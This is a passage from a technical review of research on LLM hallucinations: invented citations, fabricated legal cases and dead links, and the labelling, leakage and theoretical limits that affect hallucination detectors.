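The failure rate rose steadily with the date that the model gave, from 27.61% invalid for references dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. The models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training data included few papers from 2025, if any. A date of 2025 was therefore almost proof that one of these models had invented the reference. The same date won't be reliable evidence for later models trained on papers from 2025, because they can cite those papers correctly. Their failure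 rate should instead become high for references dated a year or two later.

Asking for recent work has a similar effect. Naser asked ten models either for "seminal" papers or for advances since 2020. The program couldn't verify 55.0% of the references given for seminal papers and 74.1% of those given for recent ones, and every model did worse on recent ones. The date limits that Zhao and colleagues set all ended in 2025, which probably explains why they lowered the share of verified references so much. Claude Sonnet's share fell from 38.1% to 11.9%.

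Even so, across references of all dates, the year is a weak clue to whether a reference is invented, because most invented ones have an unremarkable year. In Naser's data, verified references were 11.7 years old on average and unverified ones 10.5.

Error rates differ more between subjects. The models Naser tested failed on 26.6% of references in language technology and AI but on 50.1% in structural engineering. In Xu and colleagues' test, the rate ranged from 28.8% for research on language to 80.2% for digital libraries. This is consistent with models inventing more references on subjects with little training data, though neither study measured the training data. The prompt can also cause invalid references. Every reference that Grok 4 produced for artificial intelligence was invalid, and a manual check showed that it had mostly pieced them together from example papers in the prompt.

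### Inventions seldom repeat

To see whether references come back when a model answers the same request again, Xu and colleagues computed

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct titles}}{\text{number of references}}$$

They calculated it separately for valid and invalid references. A score of 0 means no title recurred. Four runs that each returned the same 30 titles would score 1 − 30/120, or 0.75, so even a perfectly consistent model can't reach 1.

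Valid references scored much higher than invalid ones for every model. DeepSeek, the most stable model, scored 0.577 for valid references and 0.226 for invalid ones. GPT-5 scored 0.512 and 0.040, so almost every title it invented was new. The references that recurred most often were to famous papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a neural network for medical images.

Invented package names are more stable. Of those that Spracklen and colleagues retested, 43% came back in all ten runs. A package name is only a word or two long and answers a narrow request, whereas a paper title has perhaps ten words, and changing one may make it count as new. Requests for papers on a broad field also allow far more varied answers. So invented titles may be unstable more because they are long and answer open-ended requests than because they are invented.

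Repetition is a useful check, at least for citations. Naser ran each prompt three times, and the program could verify 28.6% of the references that a model gave only once, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. Agreement between models was an even better check. Of the titles that only one of the ten models produced, 16.5% were verifiable, compared with 87.4% of those from two models and 95.6% of those from three or more.

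Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a paper is real when the models are closely related. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs of models shared 15–25%. About one in six of the titles the check would reject are real papers that only one model cited.

### Distorted papers or made-up ones

A program scored how closely each reference matched the nearest database record, giving up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. It treated references scoring 80 or more as verified, and Naser grouped the rest by how close the match was. The last column below leaves out the "probable real" group.

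| Best score | Naser's label | Share of unverified references | Share without "probable real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | probable real | 58.3% | – |
| 50–64 | near miss | 31% | 74% |
| 30–49 | distant chimera | 4.7% | 11% |
| below 30 | fabrication | 6.0% | 14% |

Naser concludes that models mostly distort real papers rather than invent new ones. But most references in the "probable real" group may not be errors. An automated web check found that 71 of 75 references with scores in that group's range were genuine. If the whole group is real, the share of bad references in the audit falls from 41.7% to 17.4%. Some may even be correct copies, because the audit included prompts that gave the models a list of real papers to choose from.

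The "near miss" label has the opposite problem. It can include papers that nobody wrote, because almost any invented title in a crowded field will resemble some real one. Suppose a real paper from 2023 had the title "Robust watermarking for source code authorship". That title and the title of the invented article on watermarking source code would share four of their eight distinct words, which would earn 30 of the 60 points for the title. The matching year would add 20, so the invented article would score 50 and count as a near miss, even with no author in common.

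The mix of errors also differs between models. Distant chimeras made up 37% of GPT-5-mini's unverified references and 29% of GPT-5-nano's, but only 1–3% for nearly every other model. Excluding the "probable real" references doesn't eliminate this difference. GPT-5-mini had the lowest failure rate of the ten models, so a model that makes fewer errors may also make different kinds of errors.

Ansari found 66 total fabrications among 100 citations, whereas Naser's figure was 6%. Much of the difference comes from their definitions. Ansari asked whether the cited paper existed, while Naser's program measured only how closely the citation resembled a real one. The watermarking article would therefore count as a total fabrication under Ansari's definition, however similar its title was to a real one.

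The samples also differ. Naser started with everything the models wrote and kept whatever the program failed to verify, including real papers with small discrepancies. Ansari's sample probably leans towards nonexistent papers because of how GPTZero's tool works, and researchers may also have corrected some wrong details before publishing their papers.

Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in papers published at eight AI and security conferences and confirmed 739 as invalid. Of these, 603 (82%) were untraceable and 136 had wrong details. The method strongly affected this result, because their program compared only titles and so would never have flagged a real title with the wrong authors for review.

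None of these percentages is a fixed property of language models, and classifiers trained on different collections would learn from different mixtures of errors.

### Who gets the credit

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the biggest audit, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The team measured how many references had no matching title before language models spread, and attributed the later increase to the models. They didn't try to decide which individual references were invented.

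By August 2025 the increase amounted to 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four sources would contain about 147,000 invented references from 2025. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the unmatched references remained in the published journal version.

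The problem looks larger when measured by the share of papers affected. In the conferences Xu and colleagues studied, the share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. Such figures also include errors spread by ordinary copying. For example, one wrong title for a paper on AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, appeared in 16 papers, apparently because the "cite" button on the reviewing site OpenReview supplied it.

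In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, authors named in invented references were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match an existing researcher. Those who did match tended to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. The names were also more often male, by 6.4 percentage points. The matching method could explain part of this. An invented paper has no true author, so the method picks someone with the same name who works on a similar subject. Prolific researchers work on more subjects, which makes them more likely to be picked.

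Invented references also list fewer authors. Zhao and colleagues report this but don't give the size of the difference in their main text. In Naser's data, unverified references list 1.81 authors on average, compared with 2.07 for verified ones. The true gap is probably wider, because 22% of the verified references shorten the author list with "et al." and only 5% of the unverified ones do. Real papers in many fields put a senior researcher last, and this pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in the invented references.

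Not all of these differences would help a detector. Zhao and colleagues found that when a paper contains invented references, its valid references also favour prominent authors. Naser's verified references show the same preference. The papers they name had a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with a typical 50 to 100 in those fields. Models seem to favour well-known researchers whether the reference is right or wrong. Prominence may help show that a model suggested a reference, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the paper exists. Naser's author counts are better evidence of an error signature, because they come from comparing models' bad references with their good ones.

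### Court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York attorney for submitting a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*). Zhao and colleagues cite press reports of similar errors in court filings as late as April 2026.

A case citation also has fields, typically the parties, the court, the year, and a volume and page in a series of law reports. A real court with a nonexistent case would be the counterpart of a real journal with a nonexistent title. Unlike an invented DOI, an invented volume and page number would usually lead to the wrong case rather than to nothing, because almost every page in a long series of reports belongs to some real decision.

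Zhao and colleagues expect invented references to be more common in legal filings than in science because they think law lacks a comparable system for checking references. They didn't measure this, and the argument is weaker for published cases, which lawyers can look up. One sanctioned brief is also not enough to estimate how often invented references appear in either field.

### When models can search

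A model with web search can copy a reference instead of recalling it, but it can still get the address wrong. Rao and colleagues studied ten search-equipped systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, most of them from 2025 or earlier. They tried to load each web address the systems cited. If a page didn't load, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and counted the address as invented if they found none. By this test, 3–13% of the addresses had probably never existed, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

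Two of the systems were "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its addresses. OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. The agents' combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the simpler systems, is misleading because Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses.

Archived copies can also hint at where a dead link came from. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had an archived copy, so the agent had probably retrieved those pages before they disappeared. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models had one, which suggests that the models made up the addresses.

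It is less clear whether search reduces the number of nonexistent papers. Xu and colleagues switched on search and step-by-step reasoning together for all 13 models, and the average share of invalid references barely changed, from 52.7% to 54.8%. GPT-5's share rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. But they used an intermediary service whose settings may not have activated each company's full search tools, so this is weak evidence against search. The search-equipped models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested mostly left out details or got them wrong, but those models started from the titles of real papers.

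Letting models check their own links can remove most of the dead ones. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and let them revise their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of addresses, often because the site blocked automated visits, and a working link doesn't guarantee that the page supports the claim. The model also has to act on the results. In a preliminary test, GPT-5-nano used the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were dead.

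## How errors are labelled for training

A classifier learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, including the wrong ones. If the labelling method accepts references with wrong authors, the classifier learns to accept them too. If the method rejects references that shorten a real paper's title, the classifier learns to treat short titles as a sign of hallucination. Researchers usually label the test data in the same way, so these errors rarely show up in test scores.

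### Matching a known answer

The simplest method is to ask questions with short, known answers and check whether the model's answer matches the known one as a string. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues did this for Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using two general-knowledge question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They counted any answer that didn't match as a hallucination.

Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, such as "the US" instead of "United States". When the researchers read 40 answers that the program had labelled as hallucinations, only one was essentially correct. But exact matching worked less well for the chat versions of the models, which phrase their answers more freely. For an experiment that included these versions, the researchers added filters for synonyms, shared word stems and similar spellings, which removed 10–45% of the supposed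 hallucinations. The filters were deliberately strict, so they probably removed some real errors too.

A looser rule labels any output that contains the reference answer as correct. It would accept "Nigeria" when the answer is "Niger", and it would accept a sentence that gives the right answer but adds a false date. Both rules can mislabel outputs if the reference answer is wrong or out of date.

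### Looking up a database

A request for papers on a topic has no single right answer, so a program has to check whether each paper the model lists exists by looking it up in a database. The errors the program misses depend on which details it compares. It also rejects real works that the database lacks, often theses, books or very recent preprints.

Naser used the 100-point matching score to label citations for training. A score of 80 or more meant "real" and anything lower meant "hallucinated", including citations in the paper's "probable real" group.

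A reference with the right title and year but completely wrong authors scores 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 and counts as real. These labels can therefore miss wrong author lists, the most common error in the references that Chen and colleagues checked. A reference with the right authors and year that leaves out the subtitle, keeping six of the title's ten distinct words, scores 36 + 20 + 20 = 76 and counts as hallucinated, although a reader could still find the paper from it.

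To check the labels, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each of three groups: those scoring at least 80, those scoring 65–79, and the rest. All 75 from the top group were real. The classifier's "hallucinated" class combines the other two groups. Applying the share of real references in each sample to its whole group gives an estimate of how many "hallucinated" labels are wrong.

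| Score | References | Real in the web check | Estimated number real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | 16,939 | 71 of 75 | 16,036 |
| Below 65 | 12,089 | 8 of 75 | 1,289 |
| Whole class | 29,028 | – | 17,325 |

By this estimate, about 60% of the references that the classifier was trained to label as hallucinated are real. Allowing for the small samples, the share is still between roughly 53% and 65%.

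Naser estimates that about 10% of the hallucinated references are real, based on the 8 in 75. The two figures differ because the paper uses "hallucinated" in two ways. The term covers only scores below 65 in the web check, where the 65–79 band has its own sample, but all scores below 80 in the classifier's training data. A sample of 75 from that larger class should have contained about 45 real references, not 8.

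These labels also change what the classifier's AUROC of 0.876 means. If the mislabelled real references looked just like the verified ones, a perfect detector of fakes would correctly rank every pair that includes a true fake, which is 40% of pairs, and half of the rest, for an AUROC of 0.70. Naser's classifier scored well above that, so it must also be separating real references that closely match a database record from those that match loosely. To reach 0.876, it would have to correctly rank at least 79% of the pairs without a true fake.

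This is plausible because the classifier's 27 features include the length of the title, whether the title has a colon, and the number of authors. Leaving out a subtitle changes the first two and lowers the match score, whether or not the paper exists. Some of the loosely matched references may contain real mistakes, because the web check looked for the title and authors and could have missed a wrong year. Even so, the classifier's score can't be taken as its accuracy at spotting nonexistent papers.

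### Adding a model that can search

Chen and colleagues labelled each field separately and checked doubtful cases twice. Their program first looked for each reference in OpenAlex, a large open index of research. If the reference had a DOI, the program looked up that DOI. Otherwise it searched by title and chose among the top ten results by title, first author and year.

This step can reject correct details. If a model attaches another paper's DOI to an otherwise correct reference, the program compares the title and authors with the wrong record. A preprint may also differ from its published version in venue or year, and OpenAlex may not have indexed a new paper yet. So when any part of a reference failed, GPT-5.4-mini searched the web and could overturn the verdict if the evidence was clear. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the final labels and agreed with 93% of them.

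By the estimate above, about 25% of all Naser's labels are wrong, so the second check seems worthwhile. However, a reference that the program wrongly accepts in full never reaches the web search, so the check removes false alarms but not missed errors. An overall agreement rate also can't show whether the remaining mistakes are concentrated in one field, such as authors.

A search model also makes mistakes. It may accept an invented paper because someone else has already cited it online, or reject a true claim because the evidence is behind a paywall. Its advantage is that it can also label individual names and dates in a long answer, which no single database covers.

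### Marking the wrong words

People can mark the exact words that are wrong, which gives a detector much more precise training data than one label for a whole answer. But people miss plausible errors if they don't look them up, just as the reviewers of the NeurIPS papers missed the invented citations. People labelling errors may also mark a true statement because it sounds unlikely, and two people can agree that a sentence is false but mark different words in it.

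Labels also depend on the instructions annotators receive. Annotators who compare a summary with its source will mark a true statement as an error if the source doesn't contain it, so their labels measure faithfulness to the source rather than truth. RAGTruth, a widely used collection with human-marked spans, is labelled this way. Its error rate also varies so much between tasks that a detector can score well by recognising the task.

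Coarser labels cause a different problem, because they can mark correct tokens as errors. Chen and colleagues gave every token in a field the label of the whole field. If a model gets three authors right and one wrong, their probe is trained on the tokens of all four names as errors. It may therefore learn partly to recognise lists that contain a mistake, rather than the mistaken name.

### Errors written to order

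Researchers can avoid most labelling mistakes by creating the errors deliberately. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, had ChatGPT write 20 wrong answers that resembled the right ones, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H. They put these answers in prompts to mislead other models, but the same procedure can produce training data for a detector. The labels are almost certain to be right, and each false statement is paired with a true one that differs in one detail.

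The drawback is that these errors aren't the generator's own. A text classifier trained on them may learn which wrong answers ChatGPT tends to produce, rather than which ones the generator does. A probe could also learn just to detect improbable words, because an inserted error may be a word to which the generator assigns a very low probability. The probe might then do well on inserted errors but fail on the generator's own, which are usually words it rates as likely.

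Some evidence suggests that a detector should be trained on errors from the model it will check. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues studied how to detect one type of error, wrong answers to questions the model can answer. They report that training data built from the model's own answers worked better than data built without regard to which questions the model could answer. *HACK* reports a similar advantage in a footnote but gives no numbers. Neither result comes from a direct comparison of inserted errors with natural ones.

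The errors in *HACK* fall between the two. The models produced them, but in response to prompts the researchers designed to cause mistakes. They call this a main limitation, because errors in ordinary use may have other causes.

### Missing knowledge and failed recall

*HACK* also separates wrong answers by cause. A model may lack the fact, or it may be able to give the right answer but still give a wrong one. To tell these apart, Simhi and colleagues had each model answer every question six times, once by always choosing the most likely token and five times with some randomness. They counted a model as knowing the fact if all six answers were correct and as lacking it if none were, and excluded the 3–5% of questions in between.

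The researchers then added text before the questions that a model had answered correctly all six times. This text was an instruction to be accurate, an imitation of a particular kind of person, or a story about a student who only needed to pass a test. With the added text, the models got about 4–14% of these questions wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

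A dataset that labels answers only as right or wrong combines errors caused by missing knowledge with a much smaller number of errors made despite knowledge. Under the instructions to be accurate, errors despite knowledge would make up about 10% of Llama's wrong answers on TriviaQA and 5% on Natural Questions, assuming the questions it never got right stayed wrong. A detector trained on such data would learn mostly from errors caused by missing knowledge, and could miss most of the others with little effect on its overall score.

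The two types of error respond differently to correction. Simhi and colleagues tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push it towards correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of errors where the model knew the answer and 5–7% of errors where it didn't. In the 2024 paper, they found a larger contrast when they added an instruction to be factual, which corrected 9–51% of the first type and at most about 3% of the second.

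Steering can't supply a fact that a model lacks, so the 5–7% suggests that some of the "missing knowledge" labels are wrong. The contrast is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had already answered the "known" questions correctly under slightly different wording, and almost any disturbance might restore some of those answers.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer also came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. When Simhi and colleagues raised the share of these confident errors in a probe's training data to 65%, the probe caught 1–5 percentage points more of them than the other methods in the comparison. The gain is small, but it shows that the mix of training errors affects which errors a detector finds.

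Different prompt wordings caused different errors, and for any two wordings only 29–47% of the combined errors occurred under both. Even so, the most encouraging result is that linear probes trained on Llama's hidden states under some wordings lost less than five percentage points of performance on TriviaQA when tested under another. The researchers conclude that the errors share an underlying mechanism.

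That may be right, but the test changed only the text before the question, keeping the same model, question source and answer format. The researchers also describe a random split of the examples. Unless they kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split, a probe could have been trained on the Greenland question with one wording and tested on it with another. Errors overlapped much less between models, at only 9–16% on questions that both models in a pair could answer.

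### Keeping training and test data apart

Leakage occurs when the same question, person or paper appears in both training and test data, which lets a classifier score well by remembering it. For example, a probe that has learned that "Arctic fox" is wrong for Greenland will classify that answer correctly in the test, even if it has learned nothing about errors in general.

Splitting individual examples at random can put the same paper or topic in both the training and test data. Chen and colleagues asked for references on each topic 24 times, so a famous paper could come up repeatedly. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also got almost no titles right on some topics and over 90% on others, so a probe could predict many labels just by recognising the topic. Chen and colleagues therefore split the data by topic, using 80% of the topics for training and the rest for testing.

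Even this split may leave some overlap, because their list includes both "Representation learning and self-supervised learning" and "Self-supervised learning for vision", and a model could easily cite the same paper for both. A stricter split would also keep all references with the same title together.

Naser split the citations into five parts at random, apparently without keeping copies of the same reference together. If a reference appeared in all three of a model's answers to a prompt, then when one copy was tested, there was a 96% chance (1 − (1/5)²) that at least one of the other two was in the training data. The exact lengths of the title, author list and journal name, together with the year, could be enough to identify a well-known paper, even though the classifier never saw the title.

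Leaving out one model at a time doesn't prevent leakage, because the other nine cite many of the same papers. Claude Haiku 4.5 shares the fewest titles with the other models, and the classifier did poorly on it (AUROC 0.739), as we would expect from leakage. But the classifier did almost as badly on GPT-5-nano (0.761), which shares over half of its titles with GPT-5-mini, so leakage can't be the whole explanation.

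Leakage can also make transfer look worse than it is. It raises the AUROC in the training domain but not in a new domain with different people and papers, so part of a large gap between the two scores may come from leakage.

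## Classifiers that read only the text

Researchers train a text-only detector by turning each labelled example into numbers and having a program learn which numbers go with which label. Naser's citation detector, a simple example, scores a reference in under a millisecond once trained.

### From a reference to a score

Naser described each of the 69,557 references by 27 features. The title features include its length and whether it contains a colon. The author features are the number of authors, the length of the author list in characters, the variety of initials and the presence of "et al." Others cover the year, the journal name (such as whether it is generic) and the DOI (such as whether its format is valid). No feature records the paper's subject or who wrote it.

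Naser compared three standard classifiers. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The other two use decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions about the features. A random forest builds many trees from random samples of the data and averages their answers. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

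| Program | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.726 | 65.2% |
| Random forest | 0.857 | 76.2% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.876 | 79.1% |

Calling every reference real would match 58.3% of the labels, so logistic regression gains only about seven points over that.

No single feature comes close to these scores. The best is the year, with an AUROC of 0.619, followed by the length of the author string (0.601), the variety of initials (0.595), "et al." (0.584) and the number of authors (0.580). "Et al." appears in 22% of the references labelled real and 5% of those labelled hallucinated. If we pick one of each at random, only the real one contains "et al." in 21% of pairs, and only the hallucinated one does in 4%. The other 75% are ties, where both contain it or neither does.

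Weak features can add up if they carry separate information. If these five were independent and normally distributed, their combined AUROC would be about 0.71. Reaching 0.876 would take about 21 independent features with AUROCs of 0.60, but only two of the 27 are that good, and four of the best five describe the author list. So gradient boosting must also be using combinations of features. Some combinations may be informative, but others may just identify well-known papers that appear in both the training and test data.

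A crude score shows how the features work on two references: an invented 2023 article on watermarking source code by "Alex Brown" and "James Wilson", and the real 2015 U-Net paper by Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox. Each feature adds its margin over guessing, such as 0.119 for the year, if the reference is closer to Naser's average for hallucinated references than to the average for real ones. For the "et al." feature, references without "et al." get the points.

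| Feature | Suspicious if | Watermarking article | U-Net paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in 2025 | under 11.1 years | 2 years: 0.119 | 10 years: 0.119 |
| Author string | under 24.9 characters | 24: 0.101 | 46: 0 |
| "et al." | absent | absent: 0.084 | absent: 0.084 |
| Number of authors | under 1.94 | 2: 0 | 3: 0 |
| Total | | 0.304 | 0.203 |

The invented article scores higher only because its authors have short names. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025), a real paper about another detector, also has two authors and a recent date. The string "Ádám Kovács, Gábor Recski" has 25 characters. If it had one letter fewer, the paper would score the same as the invented article.

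### What the labels and prompts contribute

The labels also depended on the authors and year, each worth 20 points in the matching score. A reference without a year could score at most 80, the minimum for a "real" label, so almost any difference in the title would make it "hallucinated". A missing year is also one of the 27 features, so the classifier can learn this rule without learning anything about whether the paper exists.

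The same overlap could produce the two main signatures that Naser reports, short author lists and recent dates. If a model names only one of a paper's four authors, the reference may lose points for the missing names. A recent paper may have come out as a preprint one year and in a journal the next, so a reference with a reasonable date can still lose 20 points. To avoid circularity, Naser left out the number of models that gave the same citation, but kept the author and year features. Because of this overlap and the many real papers labeled "hallucinated", the AUROC of 0.876 mostly measures how well the classifier predicts the matching program's labels.

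The prompts that supplied a list of real papers may have added another shortcut. Each asked the model to choose five papers. The number of responses implies about 606 of these prompts per model, so they could account for up to 30,300 of the references, or 44%. References copied from a list should nearly always be real, and they may keep the list's format. The other prompts told models to name all the authors. If the supplied lists used "et al." for papers with many authors, that alone could explain why it is more common in verified references. Retraining the classifier without the copied references would show how much they matter, but Naser doesn't report doing this.

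### New generators, but no new fields

When Naser left one generator at a time out of the training data, the AUROC averaged 0.834 but ranged from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.672 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. It was above 0.876 for five of the ten generators, so the lower average comes mainly from Kimi, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-nano.

Kimi's references seem hard to classify even with training examples from Kimi. Naser reports that leaving those examples out lowers the score by 0.135, which implies a score of about 0.81 when they are included. For someone checking a new model, the wide range of scores matters more than the average, because the test offers no way to predict whether that model will resemble GPT-4o-mini or Kimi.

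The test changed the generator but kept the same prompts, so the classifier could still use any shortcut the supplied lists had created. For example, it scored 0.888 on GPT-5-mini's references, but up to 3,030 of that model's 3,555 references may be copies from the lists. For this model, the classifier may mostly have separated copied references from recalled ones.

The classifier was trained on all four academic fields in every test, so its transfer to a new field is untested. Such a test would be easy to run because the prompts are identically worded.

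Scores may well drop in a new field, because anything a classifier had learned about the old fields' failure rates would be useless or misleading there. References in structural engineering failed almost twice as often as those in language technology. If each field supplied a quarter of the references, a classifier that recognised only the field would score about 0.595, nearly as high as the score from the length of the author string. Journal names could reveal the field, and logistic regression gave its largest weights to two features of the journal name.

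### A limit on reading form

Even an ideal classifier can do only as well as the difference between real and invented items allows. Total variation distance (TV) measures that difference. It is the largest gap between the two groups' probabilities of having any property, or combination of properties, that the classifier can see. If 22% of one group and 5% of the other contain "et al.", TV is at least 0.17. It is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. For any detector,

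$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

Sadasivan and colleagues proved the bound in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). They were studying detectors of AI-written text, but the theorem holds for any two distributions. At any alarm threshold, the share of invented items flagged can exceed the share of real items flagged by at most TV. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second. That curve can't rise more than TV above the diagonal that represents guessing, or above 1, so the bound is the area under the lower of these two limits.

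If TV is 0.1, the upper bound on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. A detector can fall well short of the bound. For a TV of 0.17, the bound is 0.656, but "et al." has an AUROC of only 0.584.

The bound depends on what information the detector uses. A complete invented reference never exactly matches a real one, so the total variation distance (TV) between complete real and invented references is 1, and a perfect bibliography would separate them without error. A lookup can come fairly close to this for real papers. When Xu and colleagues compared titles with databases, only 0.4% of the references from real papers fell at or below the cut-off for a match. The bound constrains a classifier that uses only features such as length and punctuation, because real and invented references may hardly differ in those.

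Better generators may make that difference smaller, because a model that matches its training text more closely should invent titles and author lists that look more like real ones. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated the total variation distance between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, and it fell as the models grew. For the estimate, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups, which discards most of the detail. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, and the study compared human text with machine text, not real facts with invented ones.

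In Naser's data, the newer model in each same-developer pair was harder to classify. The AUROC fell from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.888 for GPT-5-mini, and from 0.893 for Haiku 3.5 to 0.739 for Haiku 4.5. Better recall can't explain the larger drop, because Haiku 4.5 failed more often than Haiku 3.5. Post-training can also give a model new habits, such as using stock names, so surface signatures may change rather than disappear.

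A detector can get around the bound by judging several outputs together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi et al., 2023) shows that TV approaches 1 as the number of independent samples from the same source grows. This could help identify a reference list in which every entry is invented. But most lists mix real and invented references, and a verdict on the whole list wouldn't show which ones to remove.

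### Detectors that compare an answer with its source

Other text classifiers read an answer together with the documents it should be based on. They detect statements that the documents don't support, so they check faithfulness rather than truth. They suit retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and a language model answers from them.

LettuceDetect is a widely compared example. Kovács and Recski built it from ModernBERT, an encoder, which is a language model that reads text but doesn't generate any. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the human-marked errors in RAGTruth. The detector takes the passages, question and answer as a single input and estimates how likely each token of the answer is to be unsupported. It flags neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 as one span. In one RAGTruth example, a passage says the third quartile splits off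 the lowest 75% of the data, but the answer says "highest 75%", so the detector should flag those words.

Kovács and Recski report an F1 score of 79.2% for deciding whether an answer contains any error. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong answers that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

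LettuceDetect scored 88.5% on prose written from structured data but only 59.7% on summaries. The first score is high partly because errors are so common in prose written from structured data. GPT-4 Turbo scored 78.3% on that task even though it flagged many correct answers along with every wrong one.

A detector could score well by learning what wrong answers tend to look like, even though catching "highest 75%" seems to require comparing the answer with the passage. One way to check is to remove the source text from the test examples. Chundru and Biswas (2026) did this in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, after fine-tuning another encoder, DeBERTa-v3, on HaluEval, a collection in which ChatGPT wrote false answers when prompted to.

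| Task | F1 with source | F1 without source |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Summarisation | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Half of the examples are false, so flagging everything would score 0.67. Without the source, the detector lost most of its advantage over that baseline on summaries, which suggests that it had been comparing them with the source. On question answering, its score barely depended on the source. Only the summary results fit Chundru and Biswas's view that the overall drop confirms "genuine entailment reasoning". Some of the drop on summaries may have occurred because inputs without sources were unlike the detector's training data, so retraining it without the sources would be a cleaner test.

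For the question-answering result, they suggest that the false answers contain implausible names and numbers. Deliberately written errors may also have a recognisable style. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B to detect errors in question answering, training and testing it on one collection at a time. It scored an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on their own collection, TRIVIA+, where the errors arose naturally.

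TRIVIA+ also has much longer passages than HaluEval, but this doesn't explain most of the difference, since the detector scored only 0.725 even on TRIVIA+ passages under 1,000 characters. A detector that is almost perfect on deliberately written errors may have learned very little about the errors models make on their own.

Answer length is one feature such a detector could use. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0 in a collection of 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions. Length can also be a real sign of error, because a longer answer has more room for mistakes. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers from Mistral tended to be longer too, and that length alone often matched or beat more complex detectors. But a detector that relied on length would miss short wrong answers, such as an incorrect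 birthday.

A detector may learn to compare facts more easily if it starts from an encoder already trained on entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. LettuceDetect had no such training. *SIRIN* (2026) tested encoders on whether a passage contained the answer to a question. An encoder based on ModernBERT had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than guessing, while a DeBERTa model with entailment training reached 0.913.

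LettuceDetect's results on other collections also suggest that it learned features specific to RAGTruth. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found it strong on RAGTruth and weak almost everywhere else. The exception was a set of summaries in which most responses contained errors, so flagging too many responses did little harm to its score. *Fast and Faithful* (2026), which describes a detector of the same design, warns that training on collections where nearly every answer is wrong makes a detector flag too many answers. Such a detector has partly learned how common errors were in its training data.

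### Agreement between answers

Comparing several answers needs no labels or training. It worked well in Naser's audit, where 95.6% of the titles given by three or more models were verifiable, compared with 16.5% of those given by only one. Checking whether a single model repeated a title also helped.

The supplied lists may inflate these figures as well, because models choosing from the same list of real papers will often pick the same ones without recalling anything. Xu and colleagues also found that valid references recur more often than invalid ones, so agreement probably helps, but it may help less with recalled references than Naser's percentages suggest.

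Bouke (2026) points out in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* that checking whether a model's repeated answers agree misses errors the model makes consistently. For instance, models repeat some invented package names in every run. A second model can catch these errors only if it doesn't make them too.

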